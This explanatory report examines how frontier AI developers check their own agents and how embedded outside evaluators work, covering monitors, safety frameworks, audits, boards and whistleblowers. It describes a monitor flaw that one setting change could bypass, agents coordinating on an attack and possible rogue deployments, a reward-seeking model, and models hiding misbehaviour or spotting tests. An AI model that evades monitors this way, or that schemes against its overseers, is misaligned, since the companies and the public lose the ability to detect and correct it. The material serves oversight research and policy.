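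A company can measure how much two monitors overlap by planting, say, 200 faults in agents' work and running both monitors on it. If the first misses 20 faults and the second catches 18 of those, the second is worth having. If the second catches only 4, the company would probably do better to spend the money on a different kind of check.

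## How well can a company check itself?

A fault in an agent's work has to get past several internal checks before it does serious harm. The researcher who assigned the work may notice it, a monitor may flag it, or a safety team may find it in tests. Farther from the work, safety frameworks and safety cases set out what the company should show before it goes ahead, auditors can examine whether the other checks work, and the board oversees the whole company. People close to the work usually know more about it, but they have more reason to want it finished.

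Companies differ, but they divide authority roughly like this:

| Check | Who decides | Main evidence | Who can overrule them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review by researchers | The person or team that assigned the work | Code, results, the agent's own account | Research managers |
| Monitoring of agents | On-call staff, once software raises an alert | Records of what agents wrote and did | Incident leaders and senior managers |
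| Safety team | The team advises, and sometimes approves | Tests of the model, analysis of possible harms | The company's leaders |
| Safety framework | The company's leaders | Test results compared with thresholds set in advance | The board |
| Safety case | The company's leaders, who accept or reject the argument | A written argument and its supporting evidence | The board |
| Internal audit (proposed) | A chief audit executive, who reports problems but doesn't stop work | Documents, interviews, logs, technical tests | The board, which approves the audit plan |
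| Board | The directors | Mostly what managers and auditors tell them | Whoever can replace the directors |

Most of the people who can overrule a check are also responsible for getting new models finished.

### Researchers, monitors and safety teams

A researcher's review can prevent harm only if the agent's work can't take effect without it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists code review among its "blocking interventions", along with isolated environments and software that stops dangerous actions. The researcher knows what the work was meant to do, but may not see its effects elsewhere. If an agent changes how experiments record their results, the change may look fine to the researcher and still break a monitor that another team runs.

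Monitoring covers work that nobody reviews. Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), sets a goal of "eyes on everything". The company plans to keep central logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for security threats and worrying behavior by both staff and AI systems.

Complete logs are not enough, though. Somebody who can stop a serious fault will hear of it only if the logs cover it, the monitor flags it, later filtering keeps the flag, and the person who reads it recognizes the problem. Suppose the rates for these four steps are 100, 90, 50 and 80 percent, all invented figures. The chance that the fault gets through all four is

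1 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 36 percent

In this example, a perfect monitor would raise the total only to 40 percent, while perfect filtering would raise it to 72 percent. Filtering deserves attention at Anthropic because people there read about 50 of the roughly 100,000 transcripts that monitors flag each week. At OpenAI in June 2026, the alert reached people, but they misjudged it.

Companies can also overlook weaknesses in their own monitors. David Rein, who works at METR, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities, according to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*

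A safety team can look for problems that no single alert would reveal, such as a model's ability to help with biological weapons. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews and approves the company's analysis of how its models could cause severe harm. But a safety team depends on the company's leaders for staff and computing power, so they can weaken it without overruling any of its decisions. *OpenAI Exodus* recounts that when Jan Leike resigned as co-leader of OpenAI's superalignment team in 2024, he claimed the company had deprived the team of resources and broken its public promises of computing power. This is the account of someone who left in protest, and OpenAI has since reported a large increase in safety work.

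### What do safety frameworks commit companies to?

A safety framework is meant to set out in advance what a company will do if a model becomes dangerous. The company names a danger, such as help with biological weapons, and sets a capability threshold for it. Staff test models against the threshold. A model that reaches it needs stronger safeguards, and if these aren't ready, the company may have to hold the model back.

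METR proposed the idea of frontier AI safety frameworks in 2023, and by December 2025 twelve companies had published one. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares them and identifies nine elements. All twelve frameworks cover safeguards for models in use, some form of accountability, and how the company will update the framework. Eleven cover the theft of model weights. Capability thresholds, the timing of tests, and conditions for halting a model's deployment each appear in nine frameworks, and conditions for halting its development appear in eight.

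Only seven companies say they will try to draw out a model's full abilities during tests. Without that effort, a dangerous model could score below a threshold because the testers used it badly.

These counts don't show how demanding each framework is. In the version of its framework that METR examined, OpenAI requires safeguards before it deploys a model with "High" capabilities. For a "Critical" model, it also requires them during development, whether or not it plans a release. Google DeepMind sets thresholds for misuse, automated AI research and misalignment. Most companies describe their thresholds in words, while xAI and the smaller developer Magic rely heavily on benchmark scores. Scores leave less room for argument, but they can miss dangers that the benchmark doesn't measure.

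METR's comparison used an older version of Anthropic's framework, under which the company would pause development if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the company did not lower any existing safeguards, but turned some demanding future ones, including security meant to resist very capable attackers, into recommendations for the whole industry.

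Anthropic reasons that if a careful developer pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this hasn't happened yet. It also keeps some commitments that apply when it is confident its competitors are taking the same precautions.

An Anthropic employee who led the change defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, partly on the grounds that some of the old requirements had distorted the company's safety work. But Zvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now consider such promises worthless. Competition is a good reason not to promise an unconditional pause, but a weaker reason to withdraw the promise later, because such a promise is useful mainly when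 it has become hard to keep.

Frameworks have probably delayed at least one model, since OpenAI paused some training around the time Astra reached the level at which the company's framework called for a pause.

Anthropic has also delayed a model since it dropped its commitment to pause. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to strengthen its safeguards against unauthorized hacking. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said he could extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress by January. So a company may hold a model back without a binding rule, but Amodei can also end this delay whenever he likes. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the delay applies to general release. Delaying general release doesn't by itself limit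 what a company does with a model internally.

Even a clear rule leaves room for judgment. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It is also met if AI progress becomes twice as fast, plausibly because of automation. Anthropic defines this as two years' normal progress in one year. If better algorithms and more computing power together normally improve models ninefold in a year, twice the rate means

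9 × 9 = 81-fold

To apply this rule, Anthropic has to estimate the normal rate, the current rate and the contribution of automation. All three are uncertain, and Anthropic would face expensive obligations if its own estimates showed that the threshold had been met. This is already a practical problem, since METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before.

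Anthropic now also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as public targets rather than hard commitments. It grades its own progress, but some goals are specific enough for outsiders to question the grade. One was to build an internal method for finding ways around its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. The method had to work at least as well as all the participants in Anthropic's bug bounty program, which pays outsiders to find such flaws. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company met this goal in October, almost three months early.

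A California law, Senate Bill 53, now requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it, but each company writes its own and can revise it. Anthropic issued five new versions of its framework between February and July 2026.

### Arguing that a model is safe

A framework states when a model needs safeguards, and a safety case has to show that the safeguards are good enough. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report includes something close to a safety case for misalignment, built from eight numbered claims. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, and that the misalignment it knows about should do little harm. It considers it very unlikely that a model has severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects its behavior everywhere. It then argues that if a model were misaligned after all, monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent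 a catastrophe in most cases.

Anthropic bases the claim about unnoticed misalignment on its experience with earlier models, experiments in which researchers designed training to produce bad behavior, a review of how it trained the current models, and tests of those models.

Setting out the claims separately helps a critic find the weak ones. Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if a model had this kind of hidden misalignment throughout. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that a model has it and a 40 percent chance that the safeguards then fail. The risk would be

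0.01 × 0.4 = 0.4 percent

These figures are invented, and the 40 percent has to be the safeguards' failure rate against a model that is already misaligned. A model that fooled the tests would probably be unusually good at fooling monitors too. If the safeguards fail against such a model 90 percent of the time, the risk more than doubles, to 0.9 percent. One limitation Anthropic lists for its argument is that its models may recognize tests more often than it believes.

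A company that writes a safety case usually wants to conclude that its system is safe, so it matters who judges the argument. Anthropic's report includes a review by Claude, the company's own model, which may find errors but is hardly independent. Anthropic writes that third parties should ideally decide which of these arguments are adequate.

### What should companies disclose about internal use?

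Outsiders can't assess an argument about internal use without knowing how the company uses its models. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* proposes disclosures in four categories. Anthropic's risk report covers much of the same information, but for a different purpose.

| Category | What the paper asks companies to disclose | What Anthropic's report covers |
|---|---|---|
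| Capabilities | Benchmark scores, differences from public models, share of internal computing spent on running internal models | Unreleased models, and whether models have hidden capabilities |
| Usage | Tasks, time that models work without human steering, share of changes to training reviewed by a human expert | The risk from internal use compared with the risk from customers' use |
| Safety measures | Safeguards, attempts to defeat them, results of tests for misalignment | How monitoring and blocking work, tests of the monitors, their limitations |
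| Governance | Banned uses, who has access, rules for staff, planned responses to bad behavior | Review before internal deployment, changes to the safety framework |

The report's detailed account of monitoring is particularly useful because it describes the monitors' limitations as well as their successes. Anthropic concludes that a misaligned model is more likely to cause a catastrophe through internal use than through customer use, which is a strong reason to disclose more about internal use.

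Anthropic organizes its report as an argument that the risk is acceptable. The paper recommends publishing facts that outsiders could compare across companies and over time, whatever each company concludes from them. The most useful of these facts may be the share of training changes that a human expert reviews. If that share fell from 80 to 20 percent in a year, outsiders would know that oversight had changed, even if the company still called the risk low.

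Disclosure could reveal a company's research strategy to competitors, and news that the company has moved much of its computing power to automated research could push them to do the same. Details of safeguards could help attackers or misaligned models evade them. The paper therefore suggests publishing summaries and giving the details confidentially to regulators and trusted third parties, though it notes that this can't remove every risk to a company's reputation, since a regulator may dislike what it learns. California already requires developers to submit quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but doesn't specify what they must disclose about that use.

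### Could internal auditors help?

Banks and publicly listed companies routinely have internal auditors, who examine whether the company's other checks work. Frontier developers already commission outside tests of their models and obtain security certificates, but *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* finds little evidence that anyone checks how well each company governs itself as a whole.

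Under the proposal, a chief audit executive would report directly to the board, so managers couldn't suppress a bad finding. The executive would identify the largest risks and propose an audit plan for the board to approve. The company would have to decide what the auditors examine, who employs them, how often they work and what information they see.

Auditors can examine the model, the systems around it or the way the company makes decisions. Model audits address the danger most directly, for example by checking whether tests of dangerous capabilities reflect the model's real behavior. But they cost the most, can delay a release, and go out of date quickly as models and methods of attack change. They also don't protect against the theft of weights. System audits cover logging, access controls and incident response, which change more slowly. Governance audits examine who can approve a release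 and whether warnings reach that person. They are the cheapest and their results stay valid longest, but they can't show whether a model is dangerous.

The Hugging Face attack shows why a company needs to audit how it handles warnings as well as its models. Staff had seen warning signs that the people leading the response to a related incident didn't know about. An auditor could have sent a realistic practice alert and checked who received it and what they did.

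In-house auditors know the company and are less likely to leak its secrets, while an outside firm is more independent. The paper favors having an internal executive bring in outside specialists. The executive could see the most sensitive material and give the specialists only what they need.

Frequent audits are more useful but take more staff time. The paper cites an estimate that major models appear about every 110 days, so an auditor who came once a year would miss more than two releases between visits. A company could audit its models often and its governance less often.

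Auditors reach firmer conclusions if they can read code and logs as well as policies and organization charts, but wider access makes leaks more likely. A company could limit this risk by giving auditors different levels of access, having them work in a secure room, or ending their access after a set time.

Reporting to the board makes auditors independent of managers only if the board is too. The paper notes an earlier concern that real independence is hard to preserve in a fast-moving company led by its founders. Auditors would also have no power to stop a training run, so the company could continue as before if the board ignored them.

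### Can a board overrule its chief executive?

A board normally has the legal power to dismiss the chief executive, which makes it the strongest internal check on paper. According to Lawfare, OpenAI's independent directors tried to remove chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023, partly because they didn't trust him to share safety-relevant information candidly. The attempt failed, and the directors most concerned with safety lost their positions instead.

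The boardroom fight over Altman shows that a legal power may be hard to use against a chief executive with enough support. One case doesn't show that every board is powerless, and the directors may have judged Altman wrongly or handled the matter badly. Their complaint also points to the more ordinary problem that a board depends on managers for most of what it knows.

The two leading companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, have since changed their arrangements. In May 2024, OpenAI created a Safety and Security Committee to advise the full board on critical safety decisions, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, elects some of its directors. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the trust the right to regular briefings and the power to request outside reviews of the company's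 risk reports and approve the reviewers (Anthropic, 2026). This gives the trust a source of information that managers don't fully control, but it still doesn't let outsiders stop a model.

### Employees who raise concerns

Employees can notice things that auditors and directors miss. In 2024 current and former staff at frontier AI companies published an open letter calling for "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", which is reprinted in VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety*. Public warnings can have a large effect. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years, and about 100 million people saw his posts about the dangers of AI, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Lawmakers responded by calling for new rules, as BNN Bloomberg's *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026) reports. But employees who resign lose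 access to the company's work, so they can give this kind of warning only once.

The law protects some employees who speak up while they still have their jobs. In Nolan (2026), *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, Charlie Bullock of the research organization LawAI explains that existing law protects California whistleblowers who go to the government, law enforcement or people inside their company, but generally not those who go to the press or private organizations. Anthropic's policy for reporting breaches of its safety framework also bans retaliation, but the company enforces that policy itself.

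A dispute at OpenAI shows why the limits of the law matter. Around the start of October 2026, the company dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organization. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was METR's technical contact there.

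OpenAI maintains that an investigation found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). The company did not connect the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face attack, and it denied that they were "about safety concerns or speaking out", according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026). It has not described the violations publicly, but Bloomberg reported that at least some of the information concerned the design of OpenAI's infrastructure, which a company could have good reason to protect.

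The three researchers deny wrongdoing, and each gives a different account of why they were fired. Korbak says he was told verbally that it was for how he had communicated with METR, and that he replied that talking to METR was his job. Wang says OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She answered that the company had given her that access for recruiting and that she had asked the IT department to remove it, which it hadn't done. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. Their joint letter adds that Balesni had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

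Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) cites a TechCrunch report that the fired researchers addressed their letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, its Safety Advisory Group and its Mission Advisory Council. They warned that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak, and worried that OpenAI might use the case to restrict outside auditors. They also denied leaking concerns about how hard Astra was to monitor.

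The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. A person can break a rule about information while doing valuable safety work, and a company can enforce a real rule selectively. OpenAI may also be unable to publish every detail of a personnel case. But if colleagues don't know what the three did wrong, they may avoid even permitted contact with evaluators. OpenAI had earlier fired two other safety researchers over alleged leaks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*.

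METR is a private organization, so by Bullock's account the law wouldn't protect an employee who gave it information without permission, even during an investigation the company had invited. Bullock thinks such disclosures probably shouldn't be protected, and companies need to keep some secrets. A company could reduce the uncertainty by writing down what staff may share with an evaluator and letting someone outside management review disputed dismissals.

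### Knowledge and self-interest

The case for self-checking rests on knowledge, speed and access. When Anthropic looked for break-ins, it searched far more records in about a day than METR's investigators could study in their six days at OpenAI. Staff also know which results look odd, and they can fix a fault without negotiating over access. Outsiders would have struggled to find most of the problems Anthropic found in Mythos Preview during internal use.

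But the company that checks a model also profits from it and decides what to do about its faults. It also influences what outsiders can learn. In a September letter, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) raised the concern that OpenAI may have limited the independent audit of the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic's delay and its unflattering reports about its own models show that companies don't always put self-interest first, but Anthropic itself chose how long to delay and what to report.

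Finding a fault and acting on it require different strengths. Suppose insiders find 80 percent of serious faults, but their company acts on only half of them because the fixes are expensive. It then deals with 40 percent. Suppose outsiders find only 40 percent but insist on action for nine in ten of those, which comes to 36 percent. If insiders had to report every serious fault to outsiders with the power to insist on action, the total would be

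0.8 × 0.9 = 72 percent

The figures are invented, but they show why replacing insiders with outsiders might achieve little while combining them could achieve a lot. The combination works only if insiders report what they find. If a manager can quietly drop half the reports, the 72 percent falls to 36, so employees need a way to report a fault without that manager's permission.

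## What can outside evaluators see, publish and change?

Until recently, outside evaluators saw frontier models much as customers do. Developers gave them access to a nearly finished model through an API, which let them send it requests over the internet. The evaluators ran their own tests and reported what the model could do. OpenAI has supported tests like these on early versions of its models since the launch of GPT-4. The tests of GPT-5 included hacking, deception and planning laboratory work.

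In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to let in embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with access to its internal systems and staff. Six people from METR now have this access at Anthropic, and four organizations have signed agreements with OpenAI. Embedded evaluators can see far more than earlier evaluators could, but they can publish only part of what they see, and they have no power to stop a training run or a release.

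### Why go inside?

Testing the finished model comes too late to prevent harm during training or internal use. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that many risks depend as much on a company's monitors and procedures as on the model. An evaluator with only API access can't find out whether the company monitors all its agents or how staff respond to alerts.

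For example, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the flaws that METR found when it attacked Anthropic's monitoring in March 2026. The system monitored only activity that it labeled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Changing a single setting gave an agent's activity a different label, and it was then no longer monitored. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. No test of the model itself would have revealed the flaw, because it was in the software around the model.

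Evaluators inside a company can also compare checkpoints. If a model's tendency to cheat rises for weeks during training and then suddenly disappears, the model might have learned to hide it, and someone who tests only the final version won't know there was ever a problem. Charnock and colleagues cite Hacker-Opus, a reward-seeking model at Anthropic. The company's automated tests did not detect severe misalignment in it, although it was very willing to join a simulated version of the attack on Hugging Face.

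Companies could send evaluators much of this material instead. Charnock and colleagues accept that remote work is possible in theory, but a copy of a company's systems goes out of date as the originals change, and evaluators would struggle to check that it was accurate. Attackers could also steal login details sent over the internet, whereas evaluators in the office can use company laptops in a secure room.

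Working in a company's office does not by itself give outside evaluators enough access. During their six days at OpenAI, the investigators from METR and Redwood Research could not query the model involved in the attack or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data.

### A report on four companies

The widest outside assessment so far is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. Each also supplied nonpublic information about what those models could do, how the company used and monitored AI internally, and how fast it was progressing. The companies provided some of this information by answering a detailed questionnaire METR designed.

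METR investigated whether the companies' own agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It sorted the evidence into means (which harmful actions agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether the attempts could get past the company's safeguards). METR concluded that agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust against efforts to detect it and shut it down. It expected the situation to get substantially worse within months.

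The July attack on Hugging Face only partly fits METR's definition. OpenAI had started the agents itself, but they coordinated for days without the company understanding what they were doing.

METR first wrote a private report for each company. The company then decided which of its nonpublic information METR could use, and METR wrote the public report. Participants saw a draft one week before publication and could comment, but METR did not need their approval, which some of its earlier agreements had required.

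The companies still had a lot of influence. They could redact or anonymize nonpublic information about themselves, and METR noted redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. Any company could also leave silently before approving the use of its information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company joined and then left because it disliked METR's findings.

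METR acknowledges that needing good relationships with the companies affected its work. It wanted to keep those relationships, so it offered the companies the silent exit and was fairly selective about which redactions it contested. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It stands by its conclusions. A reader commented that METR needs these relationships more than the companies need its evaluations, which seems right as long as participation is voluntary.

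Announcing the participants at the start would let readers know which companies had declined or dropped out, though it might put some off joining.

### Was Anthropic's research twice as fast?

Between August and October 2026, METR studied one company, Anthropic, in more depth to learn how much AI was speeding up research there. Anthropic gave METR a private version of the August risk report and extensive other data.

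The public version of that report described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2", the level at which Anthropic would reach its threshold for automated research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the private version was less certain. Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

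The difference is tiny. If models normally improve ninefold in a year, a factor of 1.97 means

9¹·⁹⁷ = 76-fold

while a factor of 2 means 81-fold. It's hard to believe that anyone can measure AI progress precisely enough to tell these apart, so a firm statement that the company was below the threshold claimed too much.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. But METR thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, a case outsiders could not have made from the public report.

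Readers can't fully check METR's case. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and to state whether its findings depended on the hidden material. It also published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

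Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other AI developers. This reason has some merit, because a public guide to automating AI research could make the danger worse. But the information is also commercially valuable, so Anthropic would have wanted to hide it anyway.

METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A second evaluator with the same access could form its own view without making anything public. Until one does, readers mostly have to trust METR's interpretation.

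### What would a credible assessment look like?

Charnock and colleagues, most of them at the research organization GovAI, set out seven questions that a developer and an evaluator should settle before work begins.

| Question | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What do evaluators examine? | Monitoring of agents, limits on what agents can do, model alignment | At least all three |
| How do they gather information? | Systems, staff, documents | All three, with the access of employees who do similar work |
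| How long does it last? | A fixed time, a flexible time, continuously | Continuously |
| When does it happen? | When the developer chooses, at regular intervals, after certain events, unannounced | All the time, with extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
| What terms apply? | Rules on access, security, independence and legal protection | Agree them in advance |
| What do evaluators publish? | Nothing, a statement that a review happened, a summary, a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
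| Where do serious concerns go? | Nowhere in particular, a senior employee, the board, a government body | A senior employee, then the board or a similar body, and eventually government |

A developer that refuses a request for information should give the evaluator a specific reason. After each assessment, the developer should publish which recommendations it will adopt and later report on its progress. Otherwise it could host evaluators indefinitely without fixing the problems they find.

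Evaluators who use systems, staff and documents together can check each against the others. For example, if a written policy is that monitors cover every agent, but an engineer mentions an exception, the evaluator could run an agent that uses the exception and see whether an alarm goes off. But testing live systems can cause false alarms, and staff may become guarded or move sensitive conversations elsewhere when evaluators are around.

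Apollo Research wants to organize the work around the developer's own safety claims, which evaluators would try to verify or disprove. It describes this method in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). At OpenAI, it will test four claims about "subversion", meaning a model's covert attempts to undermine attempts to align or control it:

- Training did not reward subversion.
- Strong tests do not provoke it.
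- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

A claim that something has never happened is much easier to disprove than to verify. One clear attempt at subversion would disprove the third claim. Suppose instead that evaluators read 3,000 randomly chosen transcripts and find no attempts. If one transcript in 1,000 contained an attempt, the chance of finding none would be

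0.999³⁰⁰⁰ = 5 percent

So the evaluators could be fairly confident that the true rate was below one in 1,000. But at a company whose agents produce 50 million transcripts a week, a rate just under that would still mean almost 50,000 attempts a week. The calculation also assumes that the evaluators would recognize an attempt, which is why Apollo Research tests the claim about detectable reasoning too.

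Ajeya Cotra argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that it is too early to speak of verifying and auditing. In Cotra's view, companies don't usually make structured claims that anyone can cleanly confirm or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. Evaluators have no equivalent of the agreed rules that accountants use to check a company's books. Cotra therefore wants the underlying evidence to be public, so that researchers can develop standards by arguing about it.

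Cotra's objection is a good reason to use the word "verified" cautiously, but a weaker reason to abandon Apollo Research's method, which, like a safety case, gives critics definite claims to dispute. It is a stronger argument against heavy redaction, because METR's findings about Anthropic rest on ambiguous evidence that would benefit from wider debate, and most of the best evidence is secret.

METR's own proposal is built around three questions. The first is about alignment, and includes whether training might be suppressing signs of worse misalignment. The second, about control, is whether a company's agents could get away with serious harm. The third is how much automation is speeding up progress.

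Whatever method evaluators use, they need some protection from the company they are studying. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, sets five conditions:

- Evaluators should be independent, keep editorial control and have no other significant business with the company.
- Companies should bring in several organizations with different expertise and let them disagree in public.
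- Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings and access, subject only to narrow and time-limited redaction, and should be able to speak directly to the board.
- Companies should not retaliate over unflattering findings, and evaluators' funding should survive such findings.
- Evaluators should have the same relevant access as senior employees who assess risk, including candid one-on-one conversations with staff.

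The signatories include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Arvind Narayanan also signed, despite arguing that society should put resilience first. Some signatories work for evaluators such as METR and Transluce and stand to benefit from better terms, though that doesn't make the terms unreasonable.

*Frontier AI Auditing*, which Miles Brundage and colleagues published in January 2026, defines four "AI Assurance Levels" for comparing assessments. They range from time-limited audits to continuous checking that should hold up even if the company is trying to deceive the auditors. Current arrangements are far from the top level. For example, when METR investigated the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI chose which dates METR could study.

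### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious people (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). It wants evaluators to see this material and publish reasoned conclusions about it. Six METR employees can use Anthropic's internal tools and systems on nearly the same terms as its own risk-assessment team, according to 春夏冬 (*アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, 2026). They also have company equipment and a place to work. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require them to redact certain sensitive information, according to EconoTimes (*Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

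Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, but gives them less access than it gives METR. It is in early discussions with Hugging Face.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, 2026, names four assessors, each with its own terms. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo Research's part, in which six people will spend four months at OpenAI. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far and will choose its own priorities within that run. It has also provisionally agreed to test the company's monitors. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

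| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who | METR, with SecureBio and Accenture on narrower terms | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| How many people | Six from METR | Six from Apollo Research, plus staff from the others |
| Access | METR's is close to that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment team | Varies by assessor, and may include unreleased models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records |
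| Duration | Ongoing | Four months for Apollo Research, six weeks for Transluce |
| Scope | Risks from Anthropic's models and its safety practices | Alignment and safeguards during training and internal use |
| Redaction and delay | Anthropic can require some redactions but can't veto METR's reports | OpenAI can request redactions and time to fix problems before publication |
| Power to halt anything | None | None |

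Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI published seven principles in September, before it had signed any of these agreements. In one of them, the company asked for time to fix problems before evaluators publish their findings. The request is reasonable if an evaluator has found a way around a monitor, since attackers or misaligned models could use the details. But the delay needs a limit, or a company could keep an embarrassing finding secret by not fixing the problem.

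### Did OpenAI keep Altman's promise?

In September, Altman pledged "employee-like access", but Transluce says its access is not comparable to that. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will be able to use a handful of models, including at least one internal model, and read raw chains of thought, selected tests and many transcripts. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether they get it.

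The rules on talking to employees have drawn particular criticism. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organizations seemed to be allowed to talk to staff. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Von Arx on why such conversations matter: "They tell you what you're missing." None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack, the messaging service where employees discuss their work. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo Research, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

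Apollo Research also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the evaluators establish it independently. This could keep rumors out of the findings, but it gives OpenAI influence over whether evaluators can publish what they hear from the people most likely to know about a problem. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo Research can say so publicly and explain how this limits its conclusions.

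The most serious restriction on Transluce is that it can't publish results about models OpenAI uses only internally. If Transluce found a problem in a model like the one that drove the attack on Hugging Face, the public report would have to leave it out. The full findings will still go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That is a real safeguard, but it depends on the committee being willing to act on findings the public can't see.

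OpenAI answers that there are no standards yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI also presents the program as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord, in which AI companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

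Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, finds that last claim plausible but notes that OpenAI did not mention Altman's stronger pledge. He is pleased that OpenAI voluntarily chose credible partners, but concludes that it has not met the pledge. That seems fair, because although a six-week review of selected tests could produce useful findings, evaluators who need permission to talk to most staff have less access than employees usually do.

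OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned the company down. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role resembles contract work. Its findings may well help OpenAI train safer models, but an organization whose main audience is OpenAI's own researchers contributes less to external oversight than the other three.

### Are embedded evaluators like bank examiners?

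When Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, he compared them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. In their daily work, both sit among employees, read internal records, question staff and have to protect the company's secrets.

Bank examiners in the United States have very different powers from outside evaluators of AI. The law entitles examiners to look into all of a national bank's affairs and to question its officers under oath. Their agencies can order a bank to stop a dangerous practice, and the bank can't end the examinations because it dislikes the findings.

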